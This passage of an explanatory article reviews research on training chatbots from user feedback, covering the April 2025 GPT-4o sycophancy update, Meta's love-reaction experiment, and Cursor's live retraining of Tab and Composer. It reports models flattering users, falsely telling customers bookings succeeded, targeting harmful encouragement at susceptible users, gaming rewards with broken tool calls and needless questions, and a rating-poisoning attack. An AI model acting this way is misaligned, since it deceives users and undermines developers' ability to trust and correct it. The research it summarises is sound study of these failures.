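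The researchers then used a program to score how toxic users' messages were. From each collection, they took 1,000 requests whose answers users had praised, 1,000 whose answers users had complained about, and 1,000 at random. In both collections, the requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic than the random ones. When the researchers read the messages, they found that users tended to praise a model for going along with an improper request. In Chatbot Arena, many of the praised exchanges were jailbreaks, attempts to talk a model out of its rules, and the users were encouraging it to keep going. So a developer who treats all praise as a sign of a good answer will sometimes reward a model for breaking its rules.

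The effect was small, though, and the evidence for it has weaknesses. In Chatbot Arena, requests that led to complaints were also slightly more toxic, so toxicity there may go with strong reactions of any kind. The researchers used GPT-4o-mini to find the feedback. When they compared its results with their own labels for whole conversations, it had found only 36% of the feedback messages, and about 39% of the messages it flagged were not feedback. The study compares groups of messages, so it does not measure what share of all the chats was harmful.

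Praise also meant different things in WildChat and Chatbot Arena. The researchers scored how specific, demanding and well thought out each request was. The requests that led to praise had the highest scores in WildChat, as one would expect if people thank a chatbot for solving a hard problem, but the lowest in Chatbot Arena. Praise can come from a satisfied user or from someone who has just got instructions they shouldn't have, and a program that counts only thanks will treat the two alike.

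People mostly complained about bad answers, not refusals. Refusals made up about 2.5% of replies in the Chatbot Arena data and under 1% in WildChat, and they were about as common before praise as before complaints. But the models in these logs are old. Vicuna-13B, an early open model, took part in over half of the Chatbot Arena conversations, and the WildChat replies come from the GPT models of 2023. People who use today's models may complain about other things.

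### What happened when researchers trained on the feedback

Liu and colleagues then trained two small models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, in several ways. The simplest was to make replies that users had praised more likely and replies they had complained about less likely. The other methods replaced the old replies with new ones written by a stronger model, GPT-4o-mini. In one version, GPT-4o-mini was given only the user's request, while in another it was also given the old reply and the complaint, and wrote a reply meant to fix what the user had disliked.

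They tested the results on MT-Bench, which has 80 short questions written by people, and on 500 questions from WildBench, whose requests are longer and come from real users. These are the scores after training on WildChat, where higher is better:

| Training | MT-Bench, Vicuna | MT-Bench, Mistral | WildBench, Vicuna | WildBench, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
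| Towards praised replies, away from criticised ones | 6.15 | 5.08 | 24.3 | 11.7 |
| New answers to random requests | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
| New answers to requests that drew complaints | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| New answers that used the complaint | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

Training on users' praise and complaints improved Mistral, which had started from a low level, but did little for Vicuna. The same method gave worse results with the Chatbot Arena data. Vicuna's WildBench score fell from 26.0 to 21.3, and Mistral's hardly changed.

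New answers from GPT-4o-mini, the stronger model, produced much bigger gains on WildBench, even when the researchers picked the requests at random, so the benefit seems to have come mostly from the model's writing rather than from users' feedback. Learning from complaints helped with the short questions on MT-Bench, but on WildBench the models that learned from them did worse than the ones that ignored them. The researchers suggest that a model trained to guess at unspoken wishes may become worse at following clear instructions.

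This result counts against the idea that chatbots improve simply by learning from everybody, but it doesn't support the fear of corruption either. The tests measured how good the answers were, and would not have detected a model that had become more willing to help with a jailbreak while getting slightly better at arithmetic.

### A more selective way to learn from users

Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), at Meta and Johns Hopkins University, had more success with the same data in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*. They first had GPT-4o sort the user messages in WildChat. Only 1.25% expressed praise. In another 26.5%, the user tried again with a comment or correction, and such messages made up 83% of those users sent after the fifth turn.

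Their first method turns such a correction into a lesson. If a user asks for advice and then adds that the answer needs some statistics, the model rewrites its first answer with statistics. The researchers store the rewrite as the better reply and the original as the worse one. They also have a model write a short summary of each user's tastes, based on that person's past conversations. Training then tries to increase

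E[ log σ( β · ( log( π(y⁺ | x, p) / π₀(y⁺ | x, p) ) − log( π(y⁻ | x, p) / π₀(y⁻ | x, p) ) ) ) ].

Here x is the conversation so far, p is the summary of the user's tastes, y⁺ is the better reply and y⁻ is the worse one. The model being trained is π, and π₀ is a frozen copy of it from before training began. The function σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, β controls how sharply the model responds to the difference between the replies, and E is the average over all examples. The expression grows as the model becomes more likely than its frozen copy to write y⁺ and less likely to write y⁻.

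The formula favours whichever reply gets the plus sign, whether or not that reply is decent. If a user's correction is "say it again, but with the slur", the obvious rewrite contains the slur, and the formula would teach the model to prefer it. This is absorption in its purest form, because one person's demand becomes the model's training target.

Jin and colleagues apply two checks. A reward model scores the original reply and the rewrite, taking the user's tastes into account, and the researchers discard any rewrite that scores lower, to guard against harmful requests. They also filter out pairs of low overall quality. The first check has an obvious weakness, because a reward model given a user's taste for slurs might score the rewrite higher. The researchers acknowledge that logs include jailbreak attempts that need careful handling, and when they tested the parts of their method separately,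 they found that filtering for quality was essential.

The researchers also deleted every reply that the GPT models had written and had a Llama model write replacements, to avoid training on another company's output. A useful side effect is that the GPT models' bad replies could not pass directly into the next model.

A second method relies even less on users' reactions. For each request, the model writes 64 replies, and the reward model picks the best and worst for that user. Users supply only the requests and hints about their preferences. After correcting for answer length, this version won 77.9% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2.0, a standard test of how well models follow instructions, which was better than any alternative the researchers tried.

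The rewriting method also raised average accuracy on four reasoning tests from 26.5% to 31.8%. However, we can learn little about the public from this result because the users were simulated. They pointed to mistakes in 10,000 wrong solutions to maths problems and always located them correctly. Real users sometimes give wrong feedback, and a few do so deliberately.

Two differences may explain why this worked better than Liu and colleagues' approach, although the groups used different models and tests, so their scores are not comparable. Liu and colleagues trained their models to imitate the rewritten answers. Jin and colleagues trained theirs on the contrast between a better and a worse reply, which they found worked better than imitation, and they also discarded more of the data. The best guess is that users' conversations are useful to a developer who selects them carefully and much less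 useful to one who doesn't.

### Whether bad data gets diluted

People who aren't worried about training on public conversations often point to the amount of data. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on more than 10 trillion tokens of text. An abusive chat of 500 tokens would be at most one part in 20 billion of that, so it is hard to believe that the chat could matter.

The argument is weaker for the later stages of training. Liu and colleagues used sets of 20,000 conversations. In a set that size, a thousand abusive chats would be 5% of the total, which is not negligible. Commercial developers may use much larger sets, but outsiders can't work out what share of the data a troll's chats make up without knowing which stage of training they are used in.

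The share of bad examples in the whole dataset may be the wrong thing to measure, because a model learns what tends to follow a particular context. Suppose an odd phrase appears in only 200 training conversations, and the chatbot's reply is abusive in 180 of them. A model that fitted this data perfectly would reply abusively to the phrase 90% of the time, whether the rest of the data consisted of a million conversations or a billion, because none of the others contain the phrase.

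If the 180 abusive replies had followed the word "hello", they would make almost no difference, because millions of other conversations also begin with "hello" and continue politely. Dilution works badly in rare situations because there are few other conversations to outweigh the abusive ones.

Real models generalise rather than fitting their data this neatly, so a model that is polite in a billion other conversations will tend to be polite after the unusual phrase too, and 180 examples may not be enough to change that. Filters may also remove the examples before training. But the calculation shows why someone poisoning the data would choose a phrase that nobody else uses, and why adding more ordinary data would not necessarily stop them.

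Most trolls use common insults in ordinary conversations rather than trying to plant a secret phrase, which would affect only the people who type it. In the training data, those insults are diluted by a huge number of exchanges in which the chatbot responded appropriately. Dilution therefore gives the most protection against what many people fear, a slur appearing in a stranger's unrelated chat.

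Having many users gives no protection against habits that a large part of the public wants to encourage. If one user in a million likes to hear slurs, the others outweigh that user, but no such majority exists to correct the model if most users like to hear that they are right.

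## What happens when users' ratings become a training signal

People who like being told they are right can give a chatbot a thumbs up for it. If the developer uses those votes as a reward signal, training can make the next model more likely to tell users they are right. This can happen without anyone intending it, since a user who gives a thumbs up for a kind word is not trying to change the chatbot and may not know that the vote affects training.

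### How several scores become one

Developers want more than one thing from a reply. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company considers whether answers are correct, helpful, safe and consistent with its published rules for the model, and also whether users like them. Each of these aims can have its own reward signal, and the simplest way to combine two signals is to add them:

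R = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂.

Here r₁ is the main reward signal, r₂ is a score based on users' thumbs, and w₁ and w₂ set how much each one counts. (The developer chooses these two settings. They are separate from the weights inside the model.)

Take an invented example. A user has written a plan for a café, believes it is ready to show to a bank, and has forgotten to include the rent. A candid reply points out the omission. It scores 0.8 on the main signal but only 0.5 on thumbs, because some users will resent it. A flattering reply praises the plan and suggests a few dishes for the menu. It scores 0.6 on the main signal and 0.9 on thumbs. If the two settings add up to 1 and thumbs count for w, the totals are

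candid: 0.8(1 − w) + 0.5w = 0.8 − 0.3w

flattering: 0.6(1 − w) + 0.9w = 0.6 + 0.3w.

The totals are equal when w is one third. When thumbs ratings have more weight than that, the flattering reply gets the higher total, even though the candid one still scores higher on the main signal. Near the threshold, a small change in w can reverse the ranking: at w = 0.3 the candid reply leads by 0.71 to 0.69, and at w = 0.4 it trails by 0.68 to 0.72.

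How far the model then moves depends on how hard the developer trains it towards the combined score. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, start from a standard formula for the ideal result of such training:

π(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) · exp(β · R(x, y)).

π₀ is the probability that the model gives reply y to request x before this training, π is the probability afterwards, and β is the strength of the training. Suppose the model originally flattered the café owner 10% of the time and was candid otherwise, and the developer lets thumbs count for half. The flattering reply then leads by 0.75 to 0.65. With β at 10, training raises the rate of flattery to 23%, and with β at 30, to 69%. If thumbs count for only a fifth, the same strong training cuts the rate to about 1%. A slight lead in the scores can therefore produce a lot of flattery, and a slight deficit can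 nearly eliminate it.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model it used in ChatGPT, and finished the next day. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, urged them to act on impulse and reinforced their negative emotions.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI had reason to think the ratings would help, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

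OpenAI's tests before the release generally looked good. The company used its standard sets of questions and an A/B test, which compares people's reactions to two versions. The small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. None of the tests used to approve releases specifically measured sycophancy, although staff had been discussing the risk for some time. Some of the expert testers who talk to each new model were worried about a change in its tone and style, and some said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had only these impressions as grounds for holding back the update. It released the update and later called this the wrong decision.

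The A/B test was poorly suited to catching this problem because it measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between replies and patterns of use. If training has made a model better at getting thumbs-up ratings, a test that counts them will show an improvement whether the replies have become better or just more pleasing. Only the expert testers were judging the model by a different standard.

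OpenAI watched the reaction over the weekend and had concluded by Sunday that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, a quick way to reduce the damage. On Monday 28 April it started restoring the previous version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours.

In what it called an "early assessment", OpenAI said that each of the changes may have contributed, and that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It added that user feedback can favour agreeable replies and had probably amplified the shift. The café example shows how this could work, because giving thumbs ratings more weight leaves the main signal with less influence. But OpenAI did not publish its settings. It also did not report retraining the model without the thumbs signal while keeping everything else the same, a test that would have shown how much of the flattery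 came from users' ratings.

Memory may also increase sycophancy, although OpenAI had no evidence that it broadly does so. A later study at Meta, *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), tested 14 models with and without a profile of the user placed just before the question. The profile added about seven percentage points to the rate at which models agreed with claims they should have challenged.

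OpenAI does not mention any attack, and its explanation does not require one. Tay's worst users knew they were making trouble, whereas these users were rating replies as intended. If OpenAI is right, the model did learn from the public, but it learned their preference for agreement rather than their words. OpenAI decided to reward that preference and to release the model despite the testers' unease.

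OpenAI first promised changes in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, where it said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". It said it would give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction and let them choose between several default personalities. In a fuller account on 2 May, it said it would treat personality and reliability problems as grounds for blocking a release, even when A/B tests looked good. It would also add tests for sycophancy, take hands-on testing more seriously, sometimes let volunteers try a model early, and announce even subtle updates and their known limitations.

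Experts who spoke to Fortune (2025) doubted that sycophancy had an easy fix. They saw it as an industry-wide problem and thought that solving it would take more substantial changes to how companies develop and train models.

### Whether people reward flattery

In controlled experiments, people rate flattering replies more highly. Cheng, Lee and colleagues tested this with 1,604 participants in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025). About half read about a dispute, imagined themselves in it, and then read a chatbot's reply. The others discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot for eight rounds. The researchers randomly chose whether the chatbot was sycophantic.

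In both experiments, people rated the sycophantic replies about 9% higher in quality, trusted the chatbot more and were more willing to use it again. They also became more convinced that they were in the right and less willing to make amends. Each person encountered only one kind of chatbot. Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings are similar, because a user normally rates a reply without seeing the more candid one the model could have written. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) published the final version of the paper in *Science*, covering three experiments with 2,405 people.

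The preference is weaker in the large collections of votes that developers train on. Bhattacharjee and colleagues examined three of them, using a language model to grade how far each reply agreed with the user and whether the user's claim was sound. The table shows how often the chosen reply was more or less agreeable than the rejected one. The gap is the share of "more" minus the share of "less".

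| Collection | Who chose | More agreeable | Equal | Less agreeable | Gap | Gap when the user made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers acting as the user | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | Real users of a public website | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 | −2.3 |

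Ties were the most common result in every collection, and some of the preference for agreement is harmless because the user was right, so it is hard to argue that people simply vote for flattery. But the Chatbot Arena figure for invalid moral and interpersonal claims is large, and it comes from the collection that most resembles ratings in a commercial chatbot. The gap there was 16.3 points when more was at stake and 7.8 when the stakes were low.

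Shapira and colleagues conjecture that ratings produce more sycophancy when the person who wrote the request also judges the reply, because someone who holds a mistaken belief will tend to prefer a reply that agrees with it. An independent rater is less likely to have the same belief. The figures for invalid claims fit this conjecture, but the collections also differ in their subjects, models and instructions. The largest overall gap also comes from HH-RLHF, whose crowdworkers were only playing the part of users.

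Even a modest bias in the votes can matter once a reward model has learned from them. Shapira and colleagues took factual questions and added a mistaken user who suggested a wrong answer or challenged a right one. For each question, they had a model write 64 replies that went along with the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30% to 40% of the questions, the replies that agreed with the mistake scored higher on average.

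They then had a model write several replies to each question and kept the one with the highest score. Choosing from more replies made the model endorse errors more often on the questions where agreement scored better, and correct them more often on the others. So whether optimising for approval increases sycophancy depends on which reply the reward model scores higher, and in this test that was the correction more often than not.

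Real users' thumbs ratings are similarly mixed. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed more than 500,000 rated interactions with Anthropic's Claude, looking for conversations that could leave someone with false beliefs or in which someone handed a moral judgement or personal decision to the chatbot. Users gave these conversations a thumbs up more often than average. The approval rate was also above average when there were signs that the user had come to believe something false. It was well below average when users had acted on the chatbot's advice or judgements in ways that did not reflect their own values, probably because many of them had already expressed regret.

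We cannot tell from these figures how the same users would have rated a more careful reply. People with personal problems may just give a thumbs up more readily than people with broken code, though the researchers found consistent patterns across subjects. In a separate test, Sharma and colleagues used a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. On 360 invented conversations designed to bring out the problem, selecting replies by the model's scores did not change the rate of such behaviour much, whereas users' raw ratings suggest a strong preference for it.

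### A live test at Meta

The clearest measurements of what happens when a developer gives user approval more weight in training come from Meta. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* compares three versions of a chatbot that differed only in the weight given to a reward model's predictions of "love" reactions. The weights for helpfulness and safety were 0.7 and 0.3 in all three. The researchers trained each version on the three goals as separate tasks, each with its own set of requests, rather than adding up the scores for each reply as in the café example. The goals still competed, because every task changed the same model.

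Meta then assigned users at random to one of the versions and collected reactions to at least a million requests for each.

| Version | How much love counted | Love reactions, compared with baseline | Helpfulness score, compared with baseline | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| Moderate | 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| Aggressive | 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

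The 28% increase in love reactions was small in absolute terms, from 100 to about 128 per 100,000 replies. The same training lowered the model's helpfulness score by 16% and also reduced its safety score. The reward model had learned to mark down some proper refusals because refusals rarely receive love reactions, and filtering its training data barely helped.

The frequent goodbyes are a case of reward hacking. Users often leave a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to receive one. The model learned in training to say goodbye more often, although saying goodbye does not make a conversation pleasant. One user typed gibberish and got a farewell, then typed more gibberish and got another. Both versions trained on these hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

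The most visible change was a more cheerful tone, with more exclamation marks. Love reactions increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. Meta did not report whether the model agreed with more false claims, so the test does not directly replicate what happened to GPT-4o. But the researchers found that their reward model was poor at distinguishing accurate replies from inaccurate ones, which would leave it unable to penalise pleasant falsehoods. They considered the moderate version a reasonable compromise and suggested that a future system could reward love reactions only when a reply also scores well on helpfulness.

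### Learning which users to manipulate

A model can treat a few people badly even when its average results across millions look good. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested whether training on ratings could produce this outcome. They used Llama 3 8B, a small, now old model, and had language models play the users. After each round of conversations, they trained the model on simulated thumbs up and thumbs down, then used the new version in the next round.

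The simulated users rewarded bad behaviour in four settings. Some wanted a chatbot therapist to approve of drug use, violence or theft. Others asked whether they should try something harmful, wanted agreement with their political views, or needed help booking a ticket when the booking tool was broken. The model had already had safety training and at first behaved well in most conversations. Within a few rounds of training, it was encouraging drug use. It also began telling customers that their bookings had succeeded, because they could not see the error and reacted badly when told about it.

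Not every user of a therapy chatbot would reward bad advice, so the researchers reduced the share who did. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to recognise them from details of their background and gave harmful encouragement almost only to them.

Suppose that two users in a hundred are susceptible and give bad encouragement a thumbs up, while everybody else gives it a thumbs down. A model that encourages everyone pleases two users and annoys 98. A model that encourages only the susceptible two annoys nobody, so it earns more approval than one that behaves well with everyone. The other 98 users can't correct this behaviour with their votes because they never see it. Rare phrases in training data escape dilution for the same reason. In a commercial product, the details that identify susceptible users could come from saved memory.

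Obvious remedies worked less well than the researchers expected:

- They mixed ordinary safety examples into the training, up to 75% of the total. This did little to stop the harmful advice, but it improved the model's results on standard safety tests, which could give a developer false confidence.
- They had another model remove conversations with harmful replies before training. This often helped, and it stopped the booking assistant from lying about successful bookings. The assistant instead learned to talk customers out of booking at all, for instance by questioning whether they really wanted to travel in such bad weather.

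Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language often failed to detect the change. When 2% of users were susceptible, the model's scores were the same as before training.

All of this happened with simulated users that the researchers had designed to reward bad behaviour. They describe one of the settings, advice on whether to try something harmful, as unrealistic. The experiment therefore does not show how many real users would reward such replies, or whether a commercial developer's other reward signals would prevent the problem. It does show that a model trained with a simple method can learn to find a small susceptible group without anyone directing it to. The same kinds of harm emerged in Google's Gemma 2 models, including one with 27 billion weights.

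### Planting false claims through ratings

Some people may also give dishonest ratings, which is a form of data poisoning. An ordinary user can send requests and rate replies but can't write the chatbot's replies. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) describes a way around this limit, in which a simulated attacker words requests so that the model sometimes produces the desired falsehood, then upvotes the replies that contain it.

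The main tests used Zephyr 7B, another small model, and 2,000 rated examples. The attacker's votes made up 200 of these, or 10%, and ordinary feedback made up the rest. In one test, the attacker tried to make the model treat an invented animal called a wag as real. On questions with two possible answers, the model chose the false statement about the animal 5% of the time before training and 51% or 65% afterwards, depending on the version of the attack. Its score on a general knowledge test barely changed, so a routine check of its abilities would not have revealed the tampering.

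The results were much weaker when the model had to answer open questions in its own words. It mostly answered questions about an invented animal or a piece of false financial news as it would have before, even with 5,000 examples, 40% of them poisoned. In a preliminary run with 10,000 examples, half of them poisoned, 16% of its answers contained the false material. An attacker would struggle to supply half of a large company's feedback, and most chatbot users ask open questions.

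The training method also mattered. The main tests used KTO, which learns from individual votes for or against a reply. The researchers repeated the test of invented facts with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from pairs of better and worse replies. The model then gave false answers to only 11% of the multiple-choice questions and in 5% of its open-ended answers. Hillel and colleagues call this comparable to the first result, but 11% is far below 51%, so their evidence that the attack works regardless of training method is thin.

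The attack was most successful at changing a habit the model could already have picked up from its training data. The attacker voted for computer code that skips a security check when connecting to a website. After training on the standard 2,000 examples, the model wrote code with this flaw in 60% of its open-ended solutions. Hillel and colleagues suggest that it is easier to make a model favour something it can already do than accept a new fact that contradicts what it has learned. If so, a campaign of ratings would be better at making a chatbot careless or rude than at making it treat wags as real.

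More honest feedback did not reliably dilute the attack. For false financial news, 100 poisoned examples among 10,000 ordinary ones raised the rate at which the model chose the false answer from 34% to 73%. The number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share of the total. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result for other training data.

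None of these tests involved a commercial company's feedback system. A company could limit how many votes it uses from one account, remove near-identical requests or check a new model before release, and the researchers acknowledge that they could not evaluate such safeguards. They did not train GPT-5 on the votes, but they found that it produced the attacker's chosen text about 43% of the time when prompted in the right way, so an attacker can get a falsehood into a rated reply even with a much stronger model.

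### Defences

One approach is to work out which raters to trust. In *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026), researchers trained simulated robots on votes from several raters, some reliable, some random and some hostile. Their method learned how far to trust each one. It could learn from a consistently hostile rater by reversing that rater's votes, but random votes contain no useful information. With three reliable raters and one hostile one, the robot eventually performed about as well as one trained on the true score. When hostile raters dominated, collecting more votes did not bring the usual improvement.

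Judging raters by their track record would be harder with a chatbot's users. Most rate too few replies to establish a record, and a company that has unlinked ratings from accounts cannot trace a user's record at all. Someone with many accounts could also spread false votes among them.

Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, avoid judging the raters at all. They consider an attacker who reverses some of the choices between two replies, and they calculate in advance how much damage each reversal could do:

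s = c · ‖ψ(x, y⁺) − ψ(x, y⁻)‖.

Here ψ turns the request x and a reply into a list of numbers, y⁺ and y⁻ are the chosen and rejected replies, and c is a constant from the training method. The more the two replies differ, the more a reversed vote can change the model. If the developer believes an attacker has reversed at most K votes, the method removes the K pairs with the highest s or reduces their influence. It can do this without knowing which votes are false, because swapping the chosen and rejected replies doesn't change s.

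The researchers prove a limit on how far an attack can then move the model, under assumptions that hold for a simple type of model. They also ran preliminary tests on small models of a more complex type. The developer may, however, throw away honest and informative votes, and has to guess K. The proof also covers only reversed votes in an existing set, while the attacker that Hillel and colleagues describe adds new conversations.

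Neither defence would have helped with GPT-4o if the votes that made it sycophantic were sincere. For that problem, Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever a reply agrees with a user's false belief:

R′ = R − λA.

A is 1 if the reply agrees with the false belief and 0 otherwise, and λ is the size of the penalty. They derive the smallest penalty that stops training from making the model more sycophantic. In the café example with thumbs counting for half, it is 0.1, equal to the flattering reply's lead. The two replies would then score the same, and the rate of flattery would stay at 10%. The penalty does not remove sycophancy that the model already had.

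This result is theoretical and relies on a program that can detect when a reply agrees with a false belief. Agreement is often implicit, as when a chatbot helps with the café menu and never mentions the rent. A model trained to score well could learn to agree in ways that the program doesn't detect.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend recruiting a more representative group of raters and making sure the training data does not reward agreement where users need correction. Developers can also replace some human ratings with scores from another model, but this does not automatically solve the problem, because somebody still has to choose the values it scores by. Bhattacharjee and colleagues picked appealing values, such as supportiveness, empathy and social harmony, that seemed likely to make a scoring model favour sycophantic replies. They trained versions of a small Llama model with scoring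 instructions that either emphasised or suppressed these values. After 1,000 steps, the versions trained with the values emphasised agreed inappropriately about three percentage points more often than those trained with them suppressed. When the values were chosen at random, emphasising them sometimes increased inappropriate agreement and sometimes reduced it.

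## Systems retrained on their users within hours

The flattering version of GPT-4o arrived in a single update, which OpenAI could withdraw. A company that retrains a model on data from its users several times a day has many more chances to release a bad change. Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in language models, has retrained two of its models this way. The training relies heavily on what users do with the code the models write.

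### Learning from the Tab key

Cursor started with Tab, a model that predicts a programmer's next edit and suggests it; the programmer presses the Tab key to accept. Jain (2025) reports in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* that the model handled over 400 million requests a day, which gave the company a large record of accepted and rejected suggestions.

In Jain's simplified version of the reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one loses 0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, a suggestion earns on average

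0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25.

The model therefore scores best by making a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. After training with a more complicated version of this reward, Tab made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. If both figures are relative, programmers accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), so the main benefit was fewer interruptions.

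The training method is the main reason for the speed. It estimates how to change the weights from

∇J = E[ ∇log π(a | s) · R(s, a) ],

where s is the state of the code, a is the model's suggestion, π is the probability of making it and R is the reward. The average has to cover suggestions from the model being trained. As soon as Cursor changes the weights, its existing data describes an older model, and it has to put the new one in front of users to get more. Releasing a checkpoint and collecting the data for the next step took 1.5 to 2 hours.

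### Composer's five-hour loop

Composer does larger jobs, such as reading through a project, running commands and editing several files. In March 2026 Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, described how Cursor had extended the method to it:

1. Cursor serves the current checkpoint to people using Auto, a setting that lets the company choose the model.
2. Software in the editor records how they respond, over billions of tokens of use.
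3. Cursor converts those responses into reward signals.
4. The training program works out how to adjust all of the model's weights and updates them.
5. Cursor runs the new version through its tests, including one called CursorBench, to look for significant regressions.
6. If the results are good, Cursor releases the new checkpoint and the cycle begins again.

The whole process takes about five hours. An insult typed at 10:00 still cannot affect anyone else's session at 10:05, but it could, in principle, have a tiny effect on the version people use that evening.

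In an A/B test of Composer 1.5, 2.28% more of the model's edits stayed in users' code, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and users' waiting time fell by 10.3%. The gains are modest, and Jackson and colleagues give no sample size or margin of error. The first two measures are also probably close to what the training rewarded, which was a weakness of the A/B test that missed GPT-4o's flattery too. The drop in waiting time is harder to dismiss, though quicker replies may account for some of the drop in dissatisfied messages.

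Cursor does not always retrain its Composer models this way. In the forum thread *Extreme fluctuations in Composer 2 performance* (2026), a user suspected that updates every five hours had ruined the newer Composer 2 within three days. Cursor's support staff replied in late April that Composer 2's checkpoint was static and that the company was not retraining the model every five hours.

### Two cases of reward hacking

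Composer often needs to make tool calls, which are requests to read a file or run a command. Cursor originally threw out any training example with an invalid tool call. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because this avoided a negative reward.

A hypothetical example shows why training would favour broken calls. Suppose a good edit scores 1, a bad edit scores −1, and Composer has a 30% chance of getting a particular edit right. Trying scores 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 on average, so a broken call, which scores 0, is better. Tab's reward also gave zero for doing nothing, which was useful because a programmer loses little when an autocomplete tool stays silent. But someone who has asked for a bug fix needs an attempt. Cursor solved the problem by counting broken calls as failures. If a broken call also scores −1, trying is better.

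The other case was harder to recognise because the behaviour is often desirable. Part of Composer's reward depended on the edits it made, so it could not lose reward for code it had not written. It learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions. Cursor wants Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous, but a quirk in the reward meant that asking never became worse than editing. Without a fix, the editing rate would have fallen steeply. Cursor noticed the problem through monitoring and changed the reward to stabilise the rate. Jackson and colleagues do not explain how they discovered the broken tool calls.

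Composer learned both tricks because of a mistake in Cursor's rules for turning programmers' responses into scores, not because any user taught it them. The training would have gone wrong even if every programmer had responded honestly.

### Whether real users expose cheating

Cursor trains Composer mainly in simulated coding environments. Jackson and colleagues argue that these are good at imitating a computer but much worse at imitating the person using it. Researchers are trying to close that gap. *MIMESIS* (2026), for example, trains an agent through repeated conversations with a learned user simulator that stays fixed throughout. An agent trained this way can learn to fit the simulator's mistakes. Federico Cassano, Cursor's research lead for Composer 2, describes another problem with simulations in Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*. He says that a model can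 sometimes detect that its environment is fake, and then tries tricks to get a better reward.

Jackson and colleagues conclude from this that reward hacking is a bigger risk with live training but also harder to get away with. A model that cheats in a simulation just gets a higher score, whereas real people with work to do will object, which essentially turns each attempted hack into a bug report.

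This is plausible for failures that programmers can see. If a program still crashes after Composer's supposed fix, the user will complain or undo the edit, whereas a simulation might miss the problem. But Cursor's examples are weak support. Both hacks developed in training with real users. Jackson and colleagues explain how only one was discovered, and in that case the company was watching the editing rate. The needless questions may well have annoyed users, but training still encouraged the model to ask them.

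Jackson and colleagues rightly add that if the reward truly captures what users want, a higher reward means a better model by definition, but whether the reward does capture this is in doubt. Users also cannot penalise flaws they do not notice. Composer usually gets its feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit, but a security flaw may take months to surface. Until then, the flawed edit stays in the code and looks like a success. Cursor expects feedback to become less frequent but clearer as agents take on longer jobs, because people will judge a finished result. This should help with bugs that appear when the job is done, but not with ones that appear much later.

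Live users are therefore a useful check on a simulation, but a poor substitute for tests that look for specific faults. Users may like a fault, as many of GPT-4o's users liked being flattered.

### What Tay lacked

Tay may have learned by reusing the words in people's messages, though Microsoft never confirmed this. Composer's training instead turns users' responses into scores for the model's own actions. A programmer who swears at Composer may therefore be giving its last edit a bad score rather than teaching it a swear word to repeat.

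The users also have different motives. Tay's tormentors wanted a shocking tweet to show an audience, while programmers using Cursor mostly want working code. Someone who accepts bad edits to corrupt Composer has to put them in a project and wait, with no visible reward. Someone with a commercial or criminal motive might still try. Each person contributes a tiny share of billions of tokens, though this dilution protects less well in rare situations. Cursor is also exploring versions of Composer for particular organisations or types of work, where each person's habits would count for more because there would be fewer users.

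Cursor also tests every new checkpoint before releasing it. There is no record of Microsoft testing what Tay picked up after its launch. Tests like Cursor's work best against sudden damage. A release every five hours could produce 33 versions in a week. If each were 0.2% worse than the last on some measure, no single comparison would look alarming, but by the end of the week the model would be more than 6% worse. Comparing each version with a fixed older one would reveal this drift, but Jackson and colleagues mention only the risk that an update is worse than its predecessor.

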